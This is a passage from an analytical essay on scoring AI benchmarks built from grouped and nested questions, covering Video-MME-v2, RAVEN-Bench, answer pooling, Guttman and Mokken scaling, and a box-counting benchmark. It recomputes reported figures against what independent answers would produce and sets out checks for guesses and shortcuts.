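A consistency group tests one ability in several ways. The *Video-MME-v2* project page gives the example of counting, with questions about how many players are in one frame, how many kinds of action are in a short clip, how often one action appears across clips, and how many segments the whole video has. These groups get the squared score. Coherence groups, which are chains like the one about Viktor, get first-error truncation.

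| | Average accuracy | Group score, all groups | Consistency groups | Coherence groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94.9% | 90.7 | 91.7 | 88.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 66.1% | 49.4 | 50.8 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5 | 55.6% | 37.0 | 37.4 | 36.3 |

Gemini-3-Pro, the best model in the comparison, is 29 points behind the human experts on average accuracy and 41 points behind on the group score. Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 both date from 2025, so the figures describe that generation. Scores also depend on how many frames of the video a model received. GPT-5 got 50 frames per video, about one every 12 seconds for a video of average length. Qwen3.5-397B scored 30.6 with 64 frames and 39.1 with 512.

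Anyone looking up a newer model's result should check whether it is plain accuracy or the group score. EvalScope's *videomme v2* page, which documents a program for running the benchmark, lists plain accuracy as the main metric. A model with 66% accuracy there could have a group score of about 49.

The paper says that only the unbroken run of right answers counts towards a coherence group's score, but it doesn't say whether the length of that run is squared. The project page describes truncation as coming "on top of non-linear scoring", which suggests that it is.

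The published scores can help check which formula was used. If the run were scored linearly, every group would earn a whole number of quarters, and an average over 281 groups would be a multiple of 0.089 percentage points. Eltahir and colleagues report coherence scores to two decimal places for eight set-ups, and six of these scores, including 8.12 and 13.75, are not multiples of that amount, so they don't come from a simple linear run. A simple squared run would give multiples of 0.022 points, but only five of the eight scores fit, about as many as expected by chance. The exact formula therefore remains uncertain, and testers who borrow the metric should state the formula they use.

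### Does the ratio of group score to accuracy measure robustness?

Video-MME-v2 divides each model's group score by its average accuracy and uses the ratio as an indicator of robustness. It reports about 75% for Gemini-3-Pro and 40% for LLaVA-Video-7B, a small model, and concludes that a lower ratio means weaker consistency within groups.

The ratio does rise with consistency. A model that correctly answers every question about half the videos and none about the rest has an average accuracy of 50%, as does a model that gets a random half of all questions right. Under the squared rule, the consistent model scores 50% and the scattered one 31%, so their ratios are 100% and 62.5%.

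However, the ratio also rises with accuracy, even if consistency stays the same. If a model's errors are independent and equally likely on every question, the squared rule predicts a ratio of 0.25 + 0.75*p*. The next table compares this prediction, which is not in the paper, with the reported ratios.

| Model | Average accuracy | Ratio predicted from accuracy alone | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
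| Gemini-3-Pro | 66.1% | 74.6% | 74.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 61.1% | 70.8% | 69.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 60.5% | 70.4% | 71.6% |
| MiMo-v2-Omni | 56.1% | 67.1% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (512 frames) | 55.9% | 66.9% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.6% | 66.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (512 frames) | 49.6% | 62.2% | 63.3% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 24.0% | 43.0% | 40.4% |

Every prediction is within three points. The formula would therefore produce most of the drop from 66.1 to 49.4 for any model that gets two thirds of its answers right, so that part of the drop isn't evidence of unusual inconsistency. Qwen3.5-397B illustrates the problem, because its ratio rises from 63% to 70% when the same model gets 512 frames instead of 64. The results of Eltahir and colleagues also fit the formula. Their largest model, Qwen3-VL-8B, had an accuracy of 30.9% and a group score of 14.9, a ratio of 48.2%, exactly as predicted.

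The prediction is exact only for the 519 consistency groups, which use the squared score, but the reported ratios also include the 281 truncated groups. The comparison is cleaner on the consistency groups alone. If its errors were independent, Gemini-3-Pro would score 49.3 on these groups, and it scored 50.8. It would have scored 66.1 if it had answered each group entirely right or entirely wrong. GPT-5 would score 37.1 with independent errors, and it scored 37.4.

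So Gemini-3-Pro appears slightly more consistent than chance. The calculation uses its accuracy over all groups, because the paper shows accuracy on the consistency groups only in a chart. If Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy on those groups was 67.3% instead of 66.1%, the extra 1.5 points would disappear. Some videos are also harder than others, which by itself makes right answers cluster.

If a model's score on a group of questions is close to what it would be if its answers were independent, that is also a reason to examine the questions. If four questions test one ability, a model that has it on a given video should tend to get all four right. Such a score suggests either that the model's ability is patchy or that the questions have less in common than the team intended.

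A tester with access to the individual answers can measure consistency directly by shuffling them. The tester randomly reassigns a model's results for the first question among the groups, does the same separately for each of the other three questions, and recomputes the group score. The average over many shuffles shows what the model would score with the same accuracy but no link between its answers. Only the difference between the real score and this average is evidence of consistency. This also works for truncated groups, because shuffling preserves the accuracy at each position. But some of the difference may still arise because some videos are harder than others.

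### RAVEN-Bench and the choice of score

Testers can also score the same answers in several ways to check whether a conclusion depends on the scoring rule, as Hu, Gu and colleagues did. Their benchmark has 100 pairs of videos filmed from an aircraft, one by an ordinary camera and one by an infrared camera. Each pair has a consistency group of eight questions, scored with the squared score, and a coherence group of four, scored with a linear truncation score. All questions have four options.

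The main score averages the accuracies on three levels of question, so it is close to plain accuracy. Across the 26 models tested, consistency scores averaged 16.9 points below the main score, and coherence scores averaged 21.8 points below it. The researchers concluded that aggregate performance overestimates how reliably models answer grouped questions.

For four of the models, they also scored the consistency groups both linearly and by the all-correct rule. UniRS is a model built for aerial and satellite images.

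| Model | Main score | Consistency groups, linear | Squared | All-correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniRS | 47.0 | 57.9 | 37.2 | 23.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.6 | 57.2 | 36.8 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 47.8 | 54.5 | 33.4 | 19.1 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 29.8 | 25.3 | 8.4 | 2.2 |

The models rank in the same order under all three rules. Hu, Gu and colleagues take this as evidence that the contrast they found isn't an artefact of squaring. But the shortfall from the main score is a separate finding. Under the linear rule, three of the four models score higher on the consistency groups than on the main score, so their shortfall comes entirely from the squaring.

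The independence check also works on a single set of questions, using the linear and squared columns. For groups of eight, the expected squared score is 0.125*p* + 0.875*p*² if the answers are independent. Gemini 3.1 Pro has *p* = 57.2%, so its expected squared score is 35.8, and its reported score is 36.8. The other three models are also within a point of their expected scores.

The all-correct column can't be right, though, because with 100 groups each score must be a whole percentage, and none of these is. The three columns are also inconsistent with each other. If Gemini 3.1 Pro got 21.2% of groups completely right and averaged 57.2% overall, its squared score would be at least 37.6, even if its other right answers were spread as evenly as possible. The figures for UniRS and Qwen3-VL-235B conflict in the same way. The check is worth copying, but these results are weak evidence about what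 it would find.

In the benchmark's control results, random guessing got 24.8 on the main score, 10.4 on consistency and 8.5 on coherence. LLaVA-Video-7B scored 29.8, 8.4 and 6.9, so it beat random guessing on individual questions but not on either group score. People who could replay the clips scored 82.3 on a sample of the questions but only 69.6 on coherence, so a drop of this size under truncation doesn't show that a model reasons less coherently than people do.

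### Lowering the guessing floor

A strict scoring rule protects against lucky guesses. The tester can also make each question harder to guess, so that a more lenient rule is enough.

One way is to remove the answer options. Hu, Gu and colleagues rewrote their questions so that six models had to answer in their own words and briefly state their evidence. Two people judged each reply, and a third settled disagreements. The average main score fell from 43.5 to 34.8, and to 27.1 when the evidence had to be correct too. Part of the first drop may come from the new wording and grading.

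Another way is to share the options among the questions, which Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) call answer pooling in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*. They put the options from several multiple-choice questions about the same passage, picture or video into one list and ask the model to assign a different option to each question. With five four-option questions, the list has 20 options. The chance of guessing one answer falls from 25% to 5%, and the chance of guessing all five falls from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 1,860,480 (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16).

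Pooling lowered the accuracy of every model tested. On QuALITY, a benchmark of questions about long articles, the accuracy of the strongest model and one of the weakest changed as follows.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary options | Accuracy, pooled | All-correct, ordinary options | All-correct, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 92.3% | 78.7% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | 46.7% | 20.0% | 3.7% |

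Eltahir and colleagues call the lost accuracy "elimination credit". A model that recognises the right answer should still find it in a longer list, but a model that chose it because the other three options looked worse may now prefer an option from another question. The longer prompt could have caused the drop instead, so they replaced all the wrong options with correct answers from unrelated groups, keeping the list the same length. Five models averaged 84% on this version, compared with 76% on the ordinary questions and 60% on the normal pool. The plausible wrong options therefore caused the drop, not the length of the list.

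Pooling can create faulty questions, because an option written for one question may also correctly answer another. Three models asked to look for such cases flagged 7.5% of the QuALITY questions, which affected 83 of 300 groups. Excluding those groups raised Gemini 3.6 Flash's pooled all-correct score from 52.0% to 56.2%.

The researchers also suggest enlarging the groups to make a benchmark harder again. When they went from three questions per group to six, Qwen3-32B's pooled all-correct score fell from 34.8% to 9.0%, while its accuracy on individual questions fell only from 69.5% to 63.9%. If errors were independent, those accuracies would give all-correct scores of 33.6% and 6.8%, so nearly all of the fall comes from requiring six right answers instead of three.

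Pooling also lets the tester remove a correct answer from the list and see whether the model notices. Eltahir and colleagues removed two of the five answers in each QuALITY group and told the models that they could reply "none". Seven of the eight open-weight models still chose an option for at least 87% of the questions that no longer had a correct answer. In a nested test, a model that does this on a prerequisite question has probably not worked out the answer, even if it picks the right option when it is listed.

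Nested questions are harder to pool than ordinary ones. They all have to appear in one prompt, so each question can contain hints about the others. Two questions about one picture may also have the same answer, as when it shows four columns and four visible boxes, and the researchers had to leave out groups where this happened. With a story, the options can reveal the plot. For example, a list with both "The insurance money pays off their debts" and "He staged the accident and left" reveals most of what happened to Viktor.

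## Checking that the lower levels really are prerequisites

A violation has two possible explanations. The model may have reached the right target answer by a shortcut, or the target may not need the sub-task. Justifying each prerequisite by reasoning alone makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it. The answers provide a further check, because a true prerequisite limits which combinations of right and wrong answers can occur.

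### The Guttman scale

Louis Guttman, a sociologist, described the strictest version of this check in the 1940s. If a test has *n* questions ordered from easiest to hardest, and each one presupposes all the easier ones, then every set of answers should be a run of right answers followed only by wrong ones. Only *n* + 1 of the 2ⁿ possible patterns fit, one for each possible number of right answers. With three questions, 4 of 8 patterns fit, and with nine questions, 10 of 512.

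The formula applies only to a single chain. If a target needs two sub-tasks that don't depend on each other, 5 of the 8 patterns fit, because a model can get either sub-task right without the other.

Each row in Guttman's data was a person answering a questionnaire, but in a nested test of one model, each row is a picture. The table gives invented results for 20 pictures of stacked boxes. For each picture, the model has to count the boxes in the top layer, the visible boxes that directly support them, and the visible boxes beneath them in the same columns.

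| Top layer | Direct support | Support column | Pictures | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 9 | Yes |
| ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 4 | Yes |
| ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 2 | Yes |
| ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 1 | Yes |
| ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | 2 | No |
| ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 1 | No |
| ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | 1 | No |
| ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | 0 | No |

Guttman measured the fit with the *coefficient of reproducibility*, which is 1 minus the proportion of answers that are errors. One way to count the errors in a pattern is to find the smallest number of answers that would have to change to make it an allowed pattern. Here each forbidden pattern needs only one change, so there are 4 errors in 60 answers, and the coefficient is 1 − 4/60 = 0.93. This is above 0.90, the level at which researchers usually accept a scale.

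That threshold is too lenient for a short chain. The model got 85% of the top-layer questions right, 75% of the direct-support questions and 60% of the support-column questions. If its answers to the three questions were unrelated, it would produce a forbidden pattern on about 26% of pictures, and the coefficient would still be 0.91.

The result also depends on how the tester counts errors. Another common method compares each pattern with the allowed pattern that has the same number of right answers. For a model that gets two questions right, the allowed pattern is the first and second. A model that gets only the first and third right therefore has two errors, one on the second question and one on the third. By this method the table contains 8 errors, and the coefficient falls to 0.87, which is too low to pass.

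### The Mokken scale

In 1971 Rob Mokken, a political scientist, proposed a probabilistic version of Guttman's scale. It tolerates occasional violations and assumes only that the chance of answering each question correctly never falls as ability rises. Unlike the coefficient of reproducibility, it also compares the number of violations with the number expected if the answers were unrelated.

Loevinger's *H* measures fit as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected errors. An error is a right answer to the harder question combined with a wrong answer to the easier one. The expected number of errors for a pair of questions is the number of pictures times the share with the easier question wrong times the share with the harder one right. For the top layer and direct support, this is 20 × 0.15 × 0.75 = 2.25.

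| Wrong answer | Right answer | Observed | Expected | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top layer | Direct support | 2 | 2.25 | 0.11 |
| Direct support | Support column | 2 | 3.00 | 0.33 |
| Top layer | Support column | 1 | 1.80 | 0.44 |
| All pairs | | 5 | 7.05 | 0.29 |

Researchers usually want an *H* of at least 0.3, so the results narrowly fail Mokken's test, although they passed Guttman's at 0.93. The separate values show that the weakness is that the model was hardly any less likely to get direct support right when it missed the top layer.

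A real test needs far more than 20 pictures. In simulations, a Mokken analysis of people's answers needed about 250 to 500 respondents when the questions were good and 1,250 to 1,750 when they were poor.

### Relation integrity and the base rate

A simpler measure is *relation integrity*, the share of right higher-level answers for which the prerequisite was also right:

*I* = P(prerequisite right | target right)

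In the invented results, the model got direct support right on 15 pictures and also got the top layer right on 13 of them, so the integrity of that arrow is 87%. That is only slightly higher than the model's accuracy on the top layer across all pictures, which was 85%. Even if two questions are unrelated, integrity will be about equal to the model's overall accuracy on the prerequisite.

The tester therefore has to compare integrity with the base rate *b*, the model's accuracy on the prerequisite over all items. A corrected value is (*I* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), which is 0 if the answers are unrelated and 1 if there are no violations. For the top layer it is (0.867 − 0.85)/0.15 = 0.11, the same as *H* for that pair. The corrected value always equals *H* when the prerequisite is the easier question, because the fraction of correct target answers that are violations is 1 − *I*, and would be 1 − *b*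 if the answers were unrelated.

If the prerequisite is harder than the target, integrity can't reach 100%. For example, if a model gets the prerequisite right on 30% of items and the target right on 50%, at least 40% of its correct target answers are violations, so its integrity is at most 60%.

An older benchmark uses the same quantity under another name. In *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built pairs of questions in which the steps of the easy one are a proper subset of the steps of the hard one. For example, the easy question asks how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each, and the hard one adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks how many windows there are. Their "consistency score" is the probability that a model answers the easy question correctly given that it answers the hard one correctly.

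| Model, mathematics | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, easy | Consistency score | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.8% | 96.2% | 96.8% | 0.16 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 4.7% | 34.3% | 57.9% | 0.36 |

GPT-4 Turbo has a much higher consistency score than Llama2, but almost all of that score reflects its accuracy on the easy questions. After correcting for that accuracy, Llama2 scores higher, even though it is a much weaker model.

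### When some items are easy at every level

Even a corrected value well above zero doesn't prove that the target needs the prerequisite. Suppose half the pictures in a test are simple and half are cluttered. A model gets each of two questions right 90% of the time on the simple pictures and 30% of the time on the cluttered ones, and the two answers are independent on each picture. The base rate is 60%. Integrity is 75%, because most of the right target answers come from simple pictures, where the prerequisite is usually right too. The corrected value is 0.38, which passes Mokken's threshold even though neither question depends on the other.

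The consistency score has this problem. For each pair of questions, Yang and colleagues estimated a model's chance of answering the easy one correctly and its chance of answering the hard one correctly, then multiplied the two. They added up these products and divided by the sum of the chances for the hard questions. Multiplying treats the two answers as independent within each pair, so the score can exceed the base rate only if the model tends to do better on both questions in some pairs than in others. The score exceeded the base rate for every model, and the researchers suggested that answering hard questions correctly helps with the easy ones. Their calculation can't detect such help because it would give the same result without it.

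A tester can reduce the problem by grouping the items by a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the model, such as the number of boxes, and comparing integrity with the base rate within each group.

### Why falling averages don't prove nesting

Some testers check only whether the average score falls from level to level, which is partly justified. If everyone who answers a hard question correctly would also answer an easier one correctly, the hard question can't be answered correctly more often than the easy one. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this rule to models' confidence. It compares a model's confidence on two-step questions, such as "In which city was the director of *Jaws* born?", with its confidence on the second step alone, "In which city was Steven Spielberg born?" A model contradicts itself if it accepts that answering the full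 question correctly requires getting the second step right, but is more confident about the full question than about the second step.

If strict nesting holds, average scores can't rise as the questions get harder, except through lucky guesses. But averages also fall when the questions are unrelated and get harder at each level. If a model gets 80%, 60% and 40% on three unrelated levels, 52% of its right answers at the top level come with at least one wrong answer at a lower level.

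*Video-MME-v2* relies on this kind of inference. Besides its groups of four questions, the benchmark has three ability levels: gathering information from the video, following how events unfold over time, and complex reasoning. The paper reports that scores fall steadily from level 1 to level 3 for all models, but its own results contradict this. It concludes from the reported fall that mistakes at level 1 carry over to level 2 and then undermine the reasoning at level 3.

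| Model and input | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro, with sound | 64.0 | 50.0 | 40.6 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, pictures only | 43.2 | 45.4 | 30.2 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, pictures only | 41.3 | 42.6 | 26.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5, pictures only | 30.5 | 32.8 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (512 frames), with subtitles | 34.4 | 36.4 | 26.2 |
| LLaVA-Video-72B, with subtitles | 21.8 | 14.8 | 16.3 |

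Several models do better at level 2 than at level 1, and LLaVA-Video-72B does better at level 3 than at level 2. Without sound, Gemini-3-Pro's score fell 21 points at level 1 but only 5 at level 2. One likely reason is that level 1 includes questions about whether the sound fits the picture, such as whether a tone of voice suits the mood. A model that can't answer those questions can still follow the order of events, so level 2 doesn't presuppose all of level 1.

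Some dependence between the levels is still plausible, since nobody can work out why a character lied without noticing what he said. To show it, the researchers would need to pair each level 3 question with the facts it requires and check whether models that get those facts wrong also get the question wrong.

### Counting the allowed patterns

In *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?*, Huang, Ojha and colleagues (2025) looked at patterns in the answers of image classifiers, which name the main object in a picture. They tested the classifiers on 36,000 generated pictures of 100 kinds of object. The pictures vary in ten ways, such as lighting or how much of the object is hidden, and each variation has easy, medium and hard versions. An easy picture might show a whole golden retriever, and a hard one might show only its snout and one eye in a pile of leaves.

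The pictures form 12,000 sets of three. As in Guttman's scheme, 4 of the 8 possible patterns of right and wrong answers are acceptable, and a classifier's score is the share of sets on which it produces an acceptable pattern. Most of the 12 classifiers scored above 85%, and the lowest scored 84.2%. Huang and colleagues concluded that the classifiers follow a human-like principle of answering a harder question only if they can answer all the easier ones.

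They also point out that very good and very bad classifiers would both score high, since getting all three pictures right and getting all three wrong are both allowed patterns. The effect is large even when accuracy is not extreme. If a classifier's accuracies on easy, medium and hard pictures are *e*, *m* and *h*, and its answers are independent of one another, it will produce an allowed pattern on a fraction *em* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *h*) of the sets.

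| Accuracy on easy, medium and hard pictures | Allowed patterns if answers are unrelated |
|---|---|
| 95%, 95%, 95% | 90.5% |
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% |
| 5%, 5%, 5% | 90.5% |
| 99%, 74%, 3% | 98% |

The last row is close to the average accuracy of six of the classifiers on pictures in which the object's size varies. These classifiers nearly always recognised the easy versions and almost never the hard ones, so a forbidden pattern could rarely occur.

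Applied to the six classifiers' average accuracies at each level, the formula gives scores between 77% and 85%. Most of a score of 85% or 90% therefore reflects how much harder the hard pictures are. The rest suggests that answers within a set are related, but shared difficulty could explain this. Faulty pictures can even raise the score. The image generator often drew the wrong breed for "African hunting dog", so a good classifier could be marked wrong on all three pictures, which is an allowed pattern. The researchers removed some of the faulty pictures by hand.

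Also, recognising one retriever in full view isn't a step in recognising another under a pile of leaves, so the three pictures in a set are difficulty tiers, not prerequisites. A high score can justify skipping questions that are probably too easy or too hard for a classifier, but not withholding credit for a right answer. The researchers skipped such questions and estimated each classifier's accuracy from a quarter of the pictures.

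### How Spatial-IQ tests its arrows

In their box-counting benchmark, published in July 2026, Rim and colleagues compared answers to easier and harder questions about the same picture. To make each picture, a program places identical objects at random in a 4×4×4 grid and lets them drop until no column has gaps. It then removes any hidden object that isn't holding up a visible one. Because every object's position is known, the program can calculate the right answer to every question.

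The main test uses 3,000 views of such stacks. The researchers asked eight models for the total and, in separate prompts, for the sub-task answers. They also collected answers from NVIDIA's annotation staff. The table shows the free-text accuracy of the staff and of the two models that did best on the total, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark has nine sub-tasks, but the researchers scored the first only in formats other than free text.

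| Task | What the responder has to report | People | Qwen | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object categorization | Kind of object | – | – | – |
| Cluster count | Separate groups of touching objects | 71.3% | 45.8% | 46.7% |
| Column count | Columns | 63.4% | 26.1% | 14.4% |
| Layer count | Layers | 96.2% | 77.0% | 70.2% |
| Visible count | Objects in view | 76.8% | 19.2% | 17.7% |
| Top layer | Objects in the highest layer | 96.4% | 21.1% | 44.9% |
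| Direct support | Visible objects directly under the top ones | 80.0% | 50.9% | 47.7% |
| Support column | All visible objects beneath the top ones | 83.5% | 42.1% | 37.9% |
| Hidden count | Visible objects resting on a hidden one | 79.9% | 49.2% | 43.6% |
| Total (target task) | All objects | 82.1% | 17.7% | 14.8% |

The weakest model got the total right on 2.1% of views. The newest of these models date from early 2026, so the figures don't cover the best models of late 2026.

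The researchers fixed four relations in advance.

- Finding the top layer comes before finding its direct support, which comes before finding the whole support column.
- Counting columns and layers comes before counting visible objects.
- Counting columns and finding the support column come before counting hidden objects.
- The total is the sum of the visible and hidden objects.

Choosing in advance which pairs of sub-tasks to check matters because nine sub-tasks form 36 pairs, and a tester who looked through all of them afterwards would find some that fit by chance.

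The accuracies in the table already show some violations. Qwen got direct support right on 50.9% of views but the top layer on only 21.1%. So on at least 29.8% of views, it correctly counted what supports the top objects but miscounted the top objects. These views account for at least 59% of its right answers about support. The wording of the question makes the top layer a prerequisite, so these answers are unsupported. Many may be guesses, because the right number is often small.

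The hidden count is even easier to get right without being able to infer hidden objects. About 51% of the views contain no hidden object, so a model that always answered zero would score about the same. The best model on this sub-task, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 51.4%. People scored 79.9%, so the question does measure some ability, but a model's right answer is weak evidence that the model can infer hidden objects.

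### Integrity in people and models

Rim and colleagues report relation integrity for the first three relations, averaged over the arrows in each. The figures in brackets are not in the paper. They show what the integrity would be if each responder had the same accuracy on every sub-task but its answers were unrelated to each other.

| Responder | Top layer → direct support → support column | Columns, layers → visible count | Columns, support column → hidden count |
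|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% (88.0%) | 84.5% (79.8%) | 78.5% (73.5%) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50.7% (34.6%) | 78.2% (51.6%) | 47.9% (34.1%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.5% (46.1%) | 56.7% (42.3%) | 34.6% (26.2%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.4% (27.7%) | 48.5% (41.1%) | 32.5% (24.7%) |
| GPT 5.4 | 54.3% (34.9%) | 56.2% (37.4%) | 28.4% (20.7%) |
| VLA-0 | 16.7% (21.8%) | 0.0% (8.9%) | 7.4% (7.7%) |

The researchers say that people largely preserve the hierarchy. People have the highest integrity in every column, but most of that comes from their high accuracy. When they got direct support right, they also got the top layer right 97.0% of the time, compared with a base rate of 96.4% over all views. Four of the models exceed their base rates by much more than people do. VLA-0, a small model trained to control robots, falls below its base rate.

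People's answers could depend on the prerequisites even if these results don't show it. People missed the top layer on only about 108 views, so there are few cases for examining what happens after a failure. Each annotator also answered 100 questions of the same kind in a row, so the answers for one picture may come from different people, in which case one person's mistake can't affect another's answer.

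The human results are evidence against the arrow from columns and layers to the visible count. People counted visible objects correctly more often than columns, and 29.4% of their correct visible counts came with a wrong count of columns or layers. A gate based on this arrow would deny them credit for those correct answers. The format of the column question may partly explain the result, because people got it right 93.6% of the time when they chose between coloured pictures instead of typing a number. Testers can check every arrow on competent people. If people often get the harder step right and the easier one wrong, the tester should rewrite the question or stop using that arrow to withhold credit.

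### Similar totals from Qwen and Gemini

For the fourth relation, Rim and colleagues checked whether each responder's total agreed with its own visible and hidden counts. They compared errors instead of raw numbers because the hidden-count question undercounts when hidden objects rest on each other. If a model reports one visible object too many and the right hidden count, its total should also be one too high.

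| | People | Qwen | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total right | 82.1% | 17.7% | 14.8% |
| Total matches the two counts | 69.1% | 64.2% | 18.6% |
| Total right when both counts are right | 90.6% | 88.9% | 48.0% |

Qwen and Gemini are about equally good at giving the total, but Qwen's totals usually agree with its counts and Gemini's usually don't. The researchers infer that Qwen roughly follows the human method of adding visible and hidden objects, and that Gemini reaches its totals some other way. However, Gemini's totals differed from its counts by 2.8 objects on average, and because the researchers asked each question only once, the mismatch may arise because Gemini counts differently each time it is given the picture. Asking for the visible count several times would show how much of the mismatch comes from this variation.

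A model's answers can also match when they are all wrong. A model that answered every picture with a total of five objects, five visible and none hidden, would match on 82.1% of views, more often than people do. It would fail to match only where hidden objects rest on each other. Qwen matched on 46% of the views where both its counts were wrong. The measure shows whether a model's answers agree, so a tester should always report it alongside the accuracy of those answers.

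People don't fit the relation perfectly either. When their visible count was wrong, the total was still right about 59% of the time.

### Separating dependence from shared difficulty

Small stacks are easier at every level. People got the total right on 95.5% of views with four to eight objects and 69.1% of views with 26 or more, while the models' average accuracy fell from 31.5% to 1.0%. Some of the models' integrity above the base rate must come from this difference in difficulty.

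Rim and colleagues controlled for differences between pictures by comparing responders on the same picture. They used pictures where only some responders got the prerequisite right, and calculated how much more often those responders got the higher question right than the others did. The difference was 28 points for direct support, with top layer as the prerequisite, and 56 points for the visible count, with columns and layers as the prerequisite. These figures are inflated because better responders tend to get both questions right. When the researchers also controlled for each responder's average performance, the difference fell from 56 to 20 points for the visible count and from 50 to 16 for the hidden count.

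Those remaining differences are statistically clear, and they are the best evidence that the answers are linked. But they don't show that one answer depends on another, because a model may interpret some kinds of picture more accurately than others. Qwen got the total right on 21.7% of pictures of textured cubes but 5.4% of pictures of factory boxes. Its answers to several questions could all be more accurate on the cubes even if none of them relied on another.

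A question that the target doesn't presuppose makes a useful comparison. The benchmark has one, which shows the stack from two sides and asks how many objects appear only in the second view. Over all responders, success on this rotated-view question had a correlation of 0.19 with getting the total right on the same picture. As expected, the correlation was higher, at 0.59, for the column, layer and visible-count questions together. The chain about the top layer reached 0.44, but when people, Claude, Gemini and GPT were taken separately, the rotated-view question was more closely related to the total than this chain was.

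The links also depend on the answer format. When models chose from three pictures, the differences along the top-layer chain shrank from about 30 points to between 1 and 4. The links were much stronger when models had to colour in the objects. Qwen-Image-Edit, a model that edits pictures, had an integrity of 67.6% on this chain, compared with the 14% expected if its answers were unrelated. Colouring in the right objects by luck is much harder than guessing a small number, so this format tests the link better.

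Another test gave each of the otherwise identical objects its own colour to make them easier to tell apart. The accuracy of Qwen, Gemini and Claude on the total rose only from 14–17% to 22–24%. Qwen got the total right on 78.9% of the 123 standard views where it also got the clusters, columns, layers and visible objects right. Those views probably include many small stacks, so the figure overstates how much getting the four sub-tasks right helps.

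Rim and colleagues don't claim that their results show how a model counts. They asked about each sub-task separately, so a model's answers can fit the decomposition even if the model never used it to reach the total. When they supplied the correct counts, accuracy on totals rose to about 80%, but the model then had little to do except add. Models they trained only on totals got many totals right but failed most of the sub-tasks, so at least some correct totals don't depend on being able to answer the easier questions.

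## Interpreting a right answer above a failed sub-task

Some violations remain even when a tester has good reason to trust an arrow. Suppose a passage about films comes with the four-option question "In which city was the director of *Jaws* born?" A model correctly picks Cincinnati but gives a wrong answer when asked who directed *Jaws*. A violation like this has four possible explanations.

- The model guessed. With four options, one guess in four is right.
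- It used a shortcut. If Cincinnati is the only birthplace in the passage, a model can pick it without working out whose birthplace it is.
- It took another valid route. The passage might say that "the director of *Jaws* returned to his native Cincinnati", which gives the answer without naming him.
- The sub-question is badly put, or harder than the target. If it reads "Who made *Jaws*?", the model might name the studio, Universal Pictures, and the grader would mark it wrong.

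If a model gets the harder task right but fails a sub-task, the result counts against it when it guessed or took a shortcut. If it used a valid method that doesn't need the sub-task, or the sub-question was badly written, the test is at fault. The tester should then correct the assumed dependency between the tasks or reword the sub-question, and should not withhold credit.

| Explanation | Check | Result if the explanation is right |
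|---|---|---|
| Lucky guess | Ask the target again, with the options in a new order | The right answer often doesn't come back |
| Shortcut | Add other people's birthplaces to the passage | The model starts picking wrong cities |
| Another valid route | Add the birthplaces, then separately delete the "native Cincinnati" sentence | The answer survives the addition but not the deletion |
| Bad sub-question | Reword it, change its format or mark it more leniently | The model now gets it right |

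Checking the sub-question first makes sense because it takes the least effort. Trying the sub-question on competent people, as with the column count in the box-counting benchmark, helps here too.

Shortcuts and valid routes are the hardest to tell apart, since both give the same right answer every time. A route is valid if the evidence the model used guarantees the answer. Deleting a sentence can show that the model relied on it, but the tester has to judge whether relying on it was legitimate.

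### How many violations guesses and slips produce

A tester can estimate how many violations to expect before looking for shortcuts. Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option target questions, each with a sub-question that the model answers in its own words and can hardly guess. The model lacks the prerequisite on 300 items. If it can only guess the target on these, it will get about 75 right, and all 75 will be violations. (If the sub-questions also had four options, it would guess some of those too, leaving about 56.)

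The model has the prerequisite on the other 700 items and gets 600 of those targets right. If it slips on 10% of the sub-questions it could answer, about 60 of these 600 also become violations.

| Source | Calculation | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses on the target | 300 × 0.25 | 75 |
| Slips on the sub-question | 600 × 0.10 | 60 |
| Expected without any shortcut | | 135 |
| Observed (invented) | | 200 |
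| Left to explain | 200 − 135 | 65 |

Chance alone can move the number of violations about 20 above or below the expected number, so 150 would need no further explanation, but 200 does. That is 65 more than expected, and the model must have had some other way to answer an estimated 65/0.75, or about 87, items, because it would have guessed a quarter of them correctly anyway.

In practice, the tester sees 370 failed sub-questions but can't tell directly that the model couldn't answer 300 of them and slipped on the other 70. If repeating the sub-questions gives a slip rate *r*, the number the model couldn't answer is (370 − 1000*r*)/(1 − *r*), which is 300 when *r* is 10%. For the same results, the expected number of violations would be about 113 at a slip rate of 5% and about 160 at 15%.

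Asking both questions again on the 200 violations filters out most of those due to chance, which makes the rest easier to examine. Only about 6 of the slips and 13 of the lucky guesses should happen again, while a stable shortcut or valid route will produce the same violation. That leaves about 106 items, of which 87 have an explanation other than chance. However, a model that can't answer may always choose the same option, in which case a lucky guess will repeat.

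### Two-step questions in HotpotQA

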